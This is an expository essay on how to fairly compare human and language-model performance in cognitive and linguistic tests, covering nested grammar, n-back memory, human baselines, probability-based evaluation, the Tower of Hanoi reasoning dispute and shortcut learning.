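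Sceptics also have a reason to discount ResNet's success. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021) points out that when two shapes in this collection differ, they usually look nothing alike. A network could therefore pass by matching shapes very roughly. One could test this explanation with pairs of shapes that differ only in a small detail.

*Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) explains that people and machines had followed different procedures. Twenty people saw the images one after another, and a person succeeded by getting seven in a row right. Machines were scored on the share of test images they got right, so the human and machine results are not comparable. A network that is right 90% of the time has only a 48% chance of getting any particular seven images right, though it would have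 many chances to start a new run.

Comparing six examples for people with a million for the best of the small networks is also less fair than it looks. People already knew what "same" means, so they only had to work out from the six examples that sameness was the rule. A network with no prior training has to learn the relation itself from the examples.

Failures that researchers call permanent tend to be failures of particular systems after a particular amount of training. Firestone limited his conclusion to the kinds of network that Kim and colleagues had tested, and that conclusion has held up better than the claim about feedforward networks in general.

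### Nested sentences

The best-known dispute about unequal conditions concerns grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...", *holds* must agree with *man*, and *are* must agree with *keys*. One subject-verb pair is nested inside the other. Many linguists regard the ability to process such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

The human results come from an Italian study by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They had found that an older type of language model used only a handful of its 1,300 units to track whether a distant subject was singular or plural. They predicted that it could not track two distant subjects at once, and it did fail on the inner verb. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance.

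Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. When the inner subject stood next to its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds are ...", the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors, and the smaller versions made errors on at most 20% of the outer verbs. When the researchers inserted three words between the inner subject and its verb, such as "near the cabinet", accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance. They concluded that grammatical processing in transformers is brittle compared with that of humans.

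The failure was narrower than this summary suggests. GPT-2 fell below chance in only one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns, the one where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are ...". It stayed above chance on the outer verb. RoBERTa fell below chance in two combinations. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, was titled *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The published version softened the title to a question.

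Lakretz and colleagues also tested two Italian transformers, which did badly even on the easier sentences. They suspected these models had received too little training and drew few conclusions from the failure, but they were less cautious about the English models.

The comparison with people was unequal in several ways. People had read Italian sentences, while the main results for transformers were in English. More importantly, Millière and Rathkopf report that people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, and the models none. Andrew Lampinen, who studies both people and language models, therefore gave models some preparation too.

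Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, summarises Lampinen's results. Lampinen tested two versions of the Chinchilla model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), placing two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost all sentence types. Both models improved considerably with eight examples. Lampinen noted that two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models handled deeper nesting than people had faced in the experiments.

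Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the difference between the two studies could come from the model as well as the prompt. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that the examples mattered, because the model stayed the same.

Sceptics may object that the examples taught the models the task. Two sentences cannot teach English grammar to a model that doesn't know it, but the model might copy something from them. If the inner verb is singular in both examples, it may favour a singular verb in the test. Experimenters can guard against this by varying the verb forms in the examples, or by using simpler sentences than those in the test. The objection also applies to the human participants, who had practised with feedback. Anyone who discounts Chinchilla's success for this reason should also discount the human scores, or test people who have had no practice.

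It is less clear why examples should help a model that has already learned the grammar. Lampinen's explanation is that a model has learned to continue every kind of text, so without examples the prompt does not show what kind of continuation the tester wants. The model might continue a question with a blank line for the answer, or with a joke. This explanation is persuasive for questions, but less so for the test by Lakretz and colleagues, which only compared the probabilities of two verb forms. Perhaps the examples lead the model to assign higher probability to carefully written text, with correct agreement over long distances, but that is only a guess.

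Some researchers still treat people's failures and models' failures differently. *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024) attributes people's trouble with nested sentences to limited working memory, but takes ChatGPT's errors as support for the view that only humans have language. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) defends this unequal treatment with the linguists' argument that extra time or memory would not help a model. Lampinen's results show that a model's errors on nested sentences can depend on something other than its knowledge of grammar, but they do not directly refute the linguists' argument, because Lampinen gave the models examples rather than extra time or memory.

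Choosing the right verb form is also easier than understanding the sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on 9,720 comprehension questions about 360 nested sentences, at six levels of complexity. As the sentences became more complex, the models did worse and relied more on plausibility. The median gap between their performance on plausible and implausible sentences grew to more than 25 points. In people, plausibility helped at some levels and hurt at others.

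Even the models' advantage on verb agreement may be weak evidence that they know more grammar than people. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's (2025) argument that models do better on such tasks because they have perfect access to all earlier words, while people have to remember them. If that is right, the human scores understate what people know about grammar, just as the original test may have understated what the models knew.

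### Checking that people and models understood the task

Researchers sometimes assume how people would behave instead of testing them. Webson and Pavlick (2022) asked language models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and gave them useful, misleading or irrelevant instructions. The models did about equally well with all three kinds. Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do much worse with misleading or irrelevant instructions, so they doubted that models use instructions as people do.

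Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested whether people, like models, do a task despite an irrelevant instruction. They collected 597 responses from online workers, who each saw one test item before anything else, so that nobody could learn from practice. One irrelevant instruction was a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English had thankfully got rid of most of them. People ignored it and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, with 79% accuracy. The four models scored between 67% and 83%. Doing the task despite an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence that a model reads instructions differently from people.

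Misleading instructions gave a different result. One prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, and the researchers chose sentences for which the correct answer was the opposite of the original task's. People answered the question they saw, so they scored zero on the original task. GPT-4 and the model T0++ scored 100% on it, so they had ignored the instruction. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its behaviour varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Half of the original criticism rested on a false belief about people, but the other half was right about most of the models of the time.

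In a small pilot by Webson and colleagues, students answered 32 questions, and some of them learned after each one whether they were right. One student was told to judge whether the second sentence paraphrased the first, but the feedback was based on whether it followed from the first. The student soon worked out the real task. Feedback can thus teach people a task that their instructions do not describe, which is a reason to look closely at the training people received in studies such as the one on nested sentences.

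A memory test raised the opposite question, whether the models had understood their instructions. In the *n*-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Gong and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 did much worse as *n* rose from 1 to 3 and concluded that it had a working memory limit of about three items, similar to the human limit.

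Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, repeated the test but made each model name the earlier letter before saying whether the letters matched, so a wrong answer showed which letter the model had looked up. Every trial had 24 letters and followed a complete worked demonstration. The table gives the share of letters that four of the eight models each looked up correctly.

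| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The weakest model, Qwen, almost always named the previous letter whatever its instructions, so it was doing the 1-back task nearly perfectly. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person made such regular errors, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the task. Gemma usually began the 2-back task correctly and drifted into the 1-back task about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into the record of its earlier responses, Gemma became more likely to keep giving them.

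The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. A system that could remember only one letter would also keep naming the previous one, so Qwen's errors could still come from a memory limit. For Gemma, the memory demands stayed the same and only the earlier answers changed, so a fixed memory limit cannot explain the extra errors. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding explains part of the poor performance. Misunderstanding the task is also a failure, since a model that cannot learn a simple rule from instructions and 24 worked steps lacks an ability that matters in practice.

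Llama, the best model, could continue to 10-back, where it named the right letter 57% of the time. It judged correctly whether the letters matched 72% of the time, but this is less impressive than the 57% because only 8 of the 24 letters in each trial were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67%. When Llama first saw demonstrations of every task from 1-back to 10-back, its accuracy at naming letters rose from 57% to 72%.

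### When identical conditions are still unequal

Hu and Lewis also tried to prepare the models as psychologists prepare people. They gave each model short practice sequences with immediate feedback, and began the test once it had answered correctly twice in a row. Qwen failed to do so in ten attempts. Llama passed the practice, but its accuracy on the 3-back task was 62%, down from 93% with the long worked demonstration, which had evidently helped it more than the kind of practice people normally get.

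Firestone recommends sometimes giving people and machines different tasks. Similarly, psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards give rodents water, children stickers and adults money, because they would learn nothing about how rats learn from seeing a rat ignore a dollar bill.

A 2026 study by Jang and colleagues, which Lappin describes, shows that the same material can affect people and models differently. People and models rated how natural various sentences sounded, sometimes after seeing a picture. The sentences came from texts published after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them. Without a picture, GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with people's (0.89). But pictures moved models' ratings towards the middle of the scale, with almost no such effect on people's. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily disregard a picture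 when they judge a sentence, while models treat it as part of the context. A test of grammar alone should therefore leave the picture out, even though people and models would both have seen it.

### What makes a human baseline sound

A human baseline is the score that people achieve on a test, used for comparison with a machine's. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found serious gaps in published baselines. Reports that language models had surpassed people on the SuperGLUE benchmark gave little information about how many people had taken the tests, how researchers had recruited them or how much their scores varied. A claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images relied on a single person.

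One person's score is weak evidence about people in general. Suppose individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. The average of four people's scores would then have a standard error of 5 points, and the average of a hundred people's scores would have a standard error of 1 point. If a machine beat the average by 3 points, that would be weak evidence that it outperforms people if four people were tested, but fairly strong evidence if a hundred were.

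Whom to test depends on the claim. A company that says its program matches doctors has to test doctors, but a claim about ordinary ability calls for ordinary people. Cowley and colleagues advise against testing members of the research team, who may know too much about how the test works. They recommend a small trial run to check whether people understand the instructions, whether the pay is fair and whether the task is too tiring. A long test can make people look less able than they are, because they get tired and machines do not. Randomizing the order of the questions for each person at least keeps fatigue from affecting the same questions for everyone.

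Online workers may also be distracted or careless. Cowley and colleagues suggest including a few very easy questions to identify inattentive people. Webson and colleagues paid workers 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer, and excluded 93 participants who finished suspiciously quickly. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they also excuse human failures, because the researchers assume that these people could have done better. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see the scores and be equally willing to exclude a model's run if, say, the software cut off its answer.

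*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, covers many of the same points. It asks developers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers also have to justify comparing different kinds of statistic, such as a model's best attempt and the average person's only attempt.

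A human baseline can also go out of date when the test changes. In another 2026 study that Lappin describes, Ilinykh and colleagues asked five models to write stories about sequences of film images, using the same instructions that people had received. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. The researchers then wrote longer instructions that required more attention to each image, and used them to collect new stories from both models and people. The best model rose to 0.46 and people fell to 0.48. If the researchers had kept the old human score, the gap would have been 0.04 instead of 0.02. Lappin gives no margin of error for these scores, so even the direction of such a small difference is uncertain.

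## Experiments that change how a model is allowed to answer

Researchers can test an excuse for a model's failure by keeping the problem the same and changing how the model has to answer. For example, they might reword the question or lift a limit on the length of the answer, then run the test again. If the same model now succeeds, the obstacle they removed probably caused the failure. If it still fails, that excuse is wrong, though another might be right. The change must not also help systems that lack the competence being tested.

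### Two ways to test the same grammar

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy test whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is good English and "Every child have studied" is not.

One way is to ask the model whether "Every child has studied" is a good sentence of English and tell it to answer yes or no. A second prompt does the same for "Every child have studied". The model gets both right only if it gives "Yes" the higher probability for the first sentence and "No" the higher probability for the second.

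The other way is to compare the probabilities of the two sentences, without asking the model anything. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these. Both sentences begin with "Every child", so that part cancels out and only the last two words matter:

- P(*has* after "Every child") × P(*studied* after "Every child has")
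- P(*have* after "Every child") × P(*studied* after "Every child have")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives *has* a probability of 2% and *have* 0.05%, then gives *studied* 0.1% after *has* and 0.15% after *have*. The products are 0.00002 for *has studied* and 0.00000075 for *have studied*, so the model gives the grammatical sentence about 27 times the probability of the other and passes.

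The same model could easily fail the first test. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 70% for the good sentence and 60% for the bad one. It then answers yes to both and gets one of two right, the same score as a program that answers yes to everything. The grammar did lower the probability of "Yes" for the bad sentence, but the model's general bias toward "Yes" hid the effect.

Hu and Levy ran both tests on six models from OpenAI and Google, using 735 pairs of sentences. Comparing probabilities gave the best results on grammar. They also tried a prompt that showed the model both sentences and asked which was better. Every model that did better than chance was more accurate with this prompt than when it judged one sentence at a time. Switching from verdicts to probabilities removes the question and also gives the model a comparison, and the comparison evidently helps even when the question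 stays.

They conclude that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar do not prove that it hasn't learned the grammar. The results support this modest conclusion. They tried only three wordings, gave the models no examples, and could not include chat models such as ChatGPT because OpenAI did not release those models' probabilities. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI also withdrew full access to the probabilities of another of its models. Outside researchers therefore often have to rely on commercial models' verdicts, even when they think verdicts are the worse test.

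### Why small models may lose more

Young children often fail a complicated version of a task and pass a simple one, while older children pass both. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested grammar by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences and, separately, by asking the model which sentence was more grammatical. The models generally did better on the probability test, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The same was true for predicting the last word of a passage. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points in its training, the probability test also detected its ability to predict words earlier than the prompt did.

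Their explanation is that a question adds work. The model has to interpret it, find the answer and retain it through the rest of the prompt, and a small model has less capacity to spare. The results fit this explanation but don't show what happens inside the models. The evidence for grammar is also fairly weak, because the statistical test only just reached the usual standard (p = 0.046) and the gap hardly changed with size in two of the model families.

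Hu and Frank also compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. A model that knows nothing will sometimes guess the right answer from a list, but will almost never write it without the list. It will therefore do better with the list even though it has no hidden ability.

One puzzle shows how an easier answer format can mislead. A chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people's first thought is $3. In the easier version, a model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, but they gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that were neither. The easier format therefore produced some passes by models that lacked the competence being tested.

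### The dispute over eighty sentences

The best-known argument about verdicts and probabilities began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada's *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023). They wrote or collected 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, that tested eight points of grammar. They asked three OpenAI models whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English, and repeated every question ten times.

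The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They answered yes to 75% of the questions, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The most extreme model, text-davinci-003, answered yes 89% of the time, accepting nearly all of the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones.

Eighty people judged the same sentences, ten people for each point of grammar. They did much better than the models on the ungrammatical sentences. They also answered more consistently and became more accurate with repetition.

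The models' inconsistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the default settings that Dentella and colleagues used, a model picks its words partly at random. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 60% will sometimes answer yes and sometimes no. But this randomness does not explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose to 85%.

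They anticipated the excuse that the models had not understood the question. They first replied that the models gave no warning that they couldn't do the task. This is a poor argument, because there is no reason to expect a warning from a system that has misunderstood the question. They also replied that if defenders can call any failed test unsuitable, nobody can refute the claim that models have humanlike language abilities. This is a fair objection, and defenders can answer it by naming a better test that the models might also fail.

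In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. They then checked whether the models gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. The models got nearly everything right except for sentences with one clause nested inside another, and people had been right on only 47% of those.

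The lower the probability a model gave a sentence compared with its partner, the fewer people had accepted that sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models tested. A model that had only picked up an accidental difference between the sentences in each pair would be unlikely to match people's judgements so closely.

Hu and colleagues also questioned which answers the original study counted as correct. The study treated "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the people who judged sentences of this type accepted them. It also counted *themselves* as an error when used for one person, which many English speakers find normal. Dentella and colleagues had blamed people's wrong answers partly on tiredness and distraction, but some of those answers may have been correct in the participants' own English.

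Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that people and models had received different instructions. People pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", whereas the models could write any answer. When the models received the instructions that people had seen, the preference for yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 was still close to chance. The difference in instructions therefore explains why it kept answering yes, but not why it was so often wrong. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than people. Because these are different models, their success doesn't excuse the older models' failures. The sentences had also been online before this test.

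### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected, among other things, that fewer than half of the sentences in the reanalysis came from their study. This is hardly a fault, since giving every sentence a partner doubles the number of sentences. Their objection to the scoring was stronger. The models were supposed to answer C for "correct" or N for "not correct", and the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" was wrongly counted as a C. Leivada et al. gave only this example, so it's hard to tell how much such replies affected the scores.

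They also objected that the models had been given pairs of sentences while people had judged single sentences. They argued that if probability reveals whether a sentence is grammatical, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best possible cut-off in the reanalysis data sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other, which is about as bad as the models' original answers.

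Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, replied that no such cut-off should exist, because the probability of a sentence depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. For example, GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Any cut-off that accepted the first sentence would also accept the second.

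They put this into a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind, and usually expresses it grammatically but occasionally makes an error. If *m* is the message and *g* records whether the writer made an error, the probability of a sentence *s* is

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. An ungrammatical sentence gets most of its probability from the message of the nearest grammatical one. In a well-matched pair the message is therefore nearly the same for both sentences, and what remains is mainly the cost of the error. In a mixed collection, differences between messages can easily outweigh that cost.

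This account predicts that models will do well on matched pairs and badly with a cut-off, and Hu and colleagues found both. On matched pairs, the models were correct about 80% of the time. For the mixed collection, the researchers measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The result never exceeded 75%, even with scores adjusted for sentence length and word frequency, and it was lower with unadjusted probabilities. As the account also predicts, models' preferences in English matched people's judgements less closely when the sentences in a pair differed more in meaning. The researchers found no clear sign of this in Chinese.

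So the missing cut-off is not evidence that the models lack grammatical knowledge. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can reject "The moon emerge" without seeing an alternative, and that a sentence's probability is not a judgement of whether it is grammatical. The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. The older models were sensitive to most of the grammatical differences in the 80 sentences, but nobody has shown that they could reliably tell whether a single sentence was grammatical. Millière therefore thinks the original negative results need strong qualification but were not worthless.

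It is still unclear whether the models' knowledge is humanlike, because neither side tested people on the matched pairs. People might also do better when given a comparison, particularly on the nested sentences.

Some failures persist even when researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences instead of asking it a question, so misunderstanding the question can't explain them. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that Llama-3 70B, a much larger model than the early GPT-2, is right on 84% of the pairs in a standard grammar benchmark. But it is at chance on some types of pair, such as those that test whether it prefers "It's herself that Anna blamed" to "It's herself that blamed Anna".

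Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that such sentences are too rare in ordinary text. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and replaced 1% of the training text with passages that contained one type of sentence the original model got wrong. For the *herself* sentences, accuracy rose from 37% to 79%, and as few as 30 examples raised it to 72%. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine types, although it stayed below chance on two of them. On the ninth, it fell from 49% to 46%.

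The models that improved had learned from different text, so their improvement does not excuse the original model's failures. It shows that this kind of network can learn most of these rules, and that the original model had not learned them.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers had a similar argument about reasoning models, except that the suspected obstacle was the length of the answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested such models on gradually harder versions of four kinds of puzzle.

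One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it. So if T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1. A single disk takes one move, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a single error made the whole answer wrong.

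Ordinary language models and reasoning models both solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. As the reasoning models approached the point of complete failure, they wrote less before answering, even though they had room to write more. They failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi puzzle even when the prompt explained how to solve it step by step. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of basic limits on the models' reasoning.

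The best-known objections came in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It argued that long lists of moves exceeded the limit on the models' output, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were cutting a list short. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

In these puzzles, several actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat has three seats, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but Apple's researchers included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. This objection is correct, because a wrong answer to an impossible puzzle is no evidence of whether a model can solve possible ones.

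The objection about output limits is only partly right. Some of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. If a move takes about ten tokens, a solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens for ten disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen, which exceeds the limit. A model that worked through all the moves before listing them would reach the limit sooner, but the limit still cannot explain failures on eight disks. A model that stops early to save space is a separate case, because it may be able to continue.

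Lawsen's reply also described a small test in which models wrote a short computer program that would print the 32,767-move solution for fifteen disks. They did this well. Writing a program avoids the output limit, but it is a different task from listing the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so a model could have memorized the program. Even a model that understands the program may not be able to carry out thousands of moves itself without a mistake.

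In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the two disputed puzzles with these faults corrected. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, and also had two models work on it together. The models still had difficulty at around eight disks. For the river-crossing test, the researchers used only solvable puzzles, and models solved some with more than a hundred pairs.

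Solving the puzzle with a hundred pairs is less impressive than it sounds. A puzzle of that size has a solution only if the boat has at least four seats, and then two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Adding pairs increases the number of crossings without making the next one harder to find. Apple's researchers had also reported a failure on a much smaller puzzle, with three pairs and two seats, which takes only eleven crossings, and neither of Lawsen's objections explains that failure.

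| Failure in the Apple study | Suggested excuse | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| River crossing with six or more pairs and three seats | The puzzle has no solution | It no longer counts as a failure, and models solved large puzzles that had solutions |
| Tower of Hanoi with thirteen or more disks | The answer is too long | The test cannot show whether the models lacked the ability |
| Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks | The answer is too long | Models still had trouble when they could answer in stages |
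| River crossing with three pairs and two seats | Neither objection applies | The failure stands for the model that made it |

The remaining Tower of Hanoi failures are real, but they don't prove that the models lacked a method. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors. Eight disks take 255 moves, so its chance of completing them is 0.99^255, or about 8%. Its chance of completing ten disks is almost zero. At 99.9% per move, the chances are 77% for eight disks and 36% for ten. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when one error spoils the whole answer.

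Slips would also explain why giving the models the method in the prompt made little difference, but not why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. And if the task is to carry out a long procedure without losing track, a model that slips often lacks the competence the task requires. A person with a pencil can check each position before making the next move, which is part of what we expect from someone who can solve such puzzles.

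### Changing the harness

Researchers can also change the harness, the software around the model. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a harness, so the same model can be part of several agents, and those agents may get very different scores.

In an invented example, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. It scores 60% with a standard harness that the testers use for every model, and 95% with a harness that the model's maker designed to manage its context, the text and other information available to the model at each step.

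The lower score is more useful for comparing models because all the models used the same software. The higher score shows how well this model does with its maker's own support.

The two scores alone cannot settle whether the model's real score is 60%, as a sceptic might say, or 95%, as an enthusiast might. The standard harness is also software that determines what the model can see and remember, so the 60% does not measure the model alone. Long games produce a lot of information, and the model might have worked out a rule and then lost the notes it needed to use it. If the maker's features only preserved what the model had already discovered, the enthusiast is right that the standard harness held it back. But if they selected the important observations for the model, they did some of the work that the games are supposed to test.

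### How much help is too much?

In *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin say, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because a model need not try in the way a person does.

This account suggests distinguishing help that gets the model to attempt the task from help that does part of the task. If a model stops after fifty moves of the Tower of Hanoi and writes "and so on", an instruction to list every move gives it no information about the puzzle. If it then completes the list, it was already able to do so. But if a program tells the model every time it makes an illegal move, a correct final list is not evidence that the model can avoid illegal moves by itself.

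The word "reliably" also excludes some generous ways of scoring. If a model solves a puzzle once in a hundred attempts and a person picks out the correct answer, it was the person who recognised it. The model deserves the credit if it checks its own attempts and picks the right one nearly every time.

Which help is acceptable depends on the competence being tested. Suppose the claim is that a model can plan a solution to the Tower of Hanoi. The tester can allow a program that records where the disks are, just as a person might be allowed a sheet of paper. A prompt that explains the method is too much help, because choosing the method is the planning. If the claim is instead that the model can follow a long procedure accurately, the tester can explain the method but shouldn't provide the program, because keeping track of the disks is much of the task. People who disagree about a score often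 have different claims in mind, so they should state the claim before they choose the help.

The same reasoning applies to the grammar tests. Comparing the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is a reasonable way to test whether the model has learned the rule. But the comparison gives too much help if the question is whether the model could proofread an essay, because finding the errors is most of that job and the experimenter has already found the place where one might occur.

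Testers can also measure how much the help contributes by giving it to a weaker model or removing parts of it. In the unfamiliar games example, they could switch off the features of the maker's harness one at a time. If the model's score stayed near 95% when the harness only stored notes the model had chosen to write, most of the credit would belong to the model. If the score fell sharply whenever the harness stopped selecting information for the model, the credit would belong to the model and the harness together.

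Someone who wants to use a system may not care how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness. A company that buys an agent, for example, gets both and wants to know how well they work together. The division matters to anyone who expects the model to do equally well elsewhere, because the next task may come without suitable software.

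## Experiments that change the problem to expose shortcuts

Researchers who doubt a model's success often suspect that some feature of the test gave the answer away. They can change that feature and see whether the model still succeeds. If it fails, they also have to check that the change did not just make the problem harder for everyone.

### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test items but fails when an incidental feature of them changes. *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes how neural networks learn such rules. Training strengthens whatever produces right answers, so if an incidental feature usually accompanies the right answer, a network may learn to respond to that feature instead of learning what its makers intended.

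The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network from 2018 that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included one. Its accuracy on those photographs was therefore poor evidence that it could recognise cancer.

Written tests contain similar clues. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) mentions multiple-choice reading questions that offer the option "All above choices are correct". That option is often the right one, and language models trained on such questions came to favour it so strongly that they chose it even when it was wrong. A student who had not read the passage could use the same shortcut. A tester can expose it by asking questions for which that option is wrong.

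In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a more general method by changing the conditions of a task but not the reasoning it requires. For example, 35 + 44 is 79 in base ten but 80 in base nine, because 5 + 4 makes a full nine to carry. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model should do about equally well in both bases if its method of addition is general, and worse in base nine if the method only fits base ten. They tested GPT-4 and three other models on a range of such tasks. The models did better than chance on most of the altered versions but worse than on the usual ones, so their methods seemed to be partly general and partly tied to familiar conditions.

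But most people who can add would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a model's drop in score is weak evidence that it relies on a shortcut until we know how much the same change affects people.

### Stories with a giveaway

In a long dispute about analogies, researchers did test people on the altered problems. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem without seeing any solved examples. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated three of the experiments, giving people and models both the original problems and altered versions.

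In one kind of problem, the solver read a short story and chose which of two others was the better analogy. In one example, a mule named Julius sees some pears that he thinks are rotten. He wants to get some to find out whether he is right, but he cannot reach them and is disappointed. The two possible answers are about a girl named Cindy. In the correct one, she thinks some records look bad, wants to buy them to test her hunch, and is disappointed because she cannot afford them. In the incorrect one, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and consoles herself by thinking that they are probably boring. Both answers are about Cindy and the records, but only the correct one has the same pattern of cause and effect as the story about Julius.

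Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story often matched the original story sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose correctly by comparing the sentences in order, without working out what caused what. They rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance and left the others unchanged. GPT-4's score fell from 31 out of 36 (86%) to 26 out of 36 (72%), and people's fell from 78% to 70%.

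GPT-4's fall looks worse than people's, but Lewis and Mitchell warn that 18 stories are too few to show whether the difference is real. The evidence that rewriting the stories lowered scores is stronger for people, who gave 720 answers to each version. Either people had been using the resemblance too, or the new stories were harder to follow. Without the human results, GPT-4's whole 14-point fall would have looked like the loss of a machine's shortcut.

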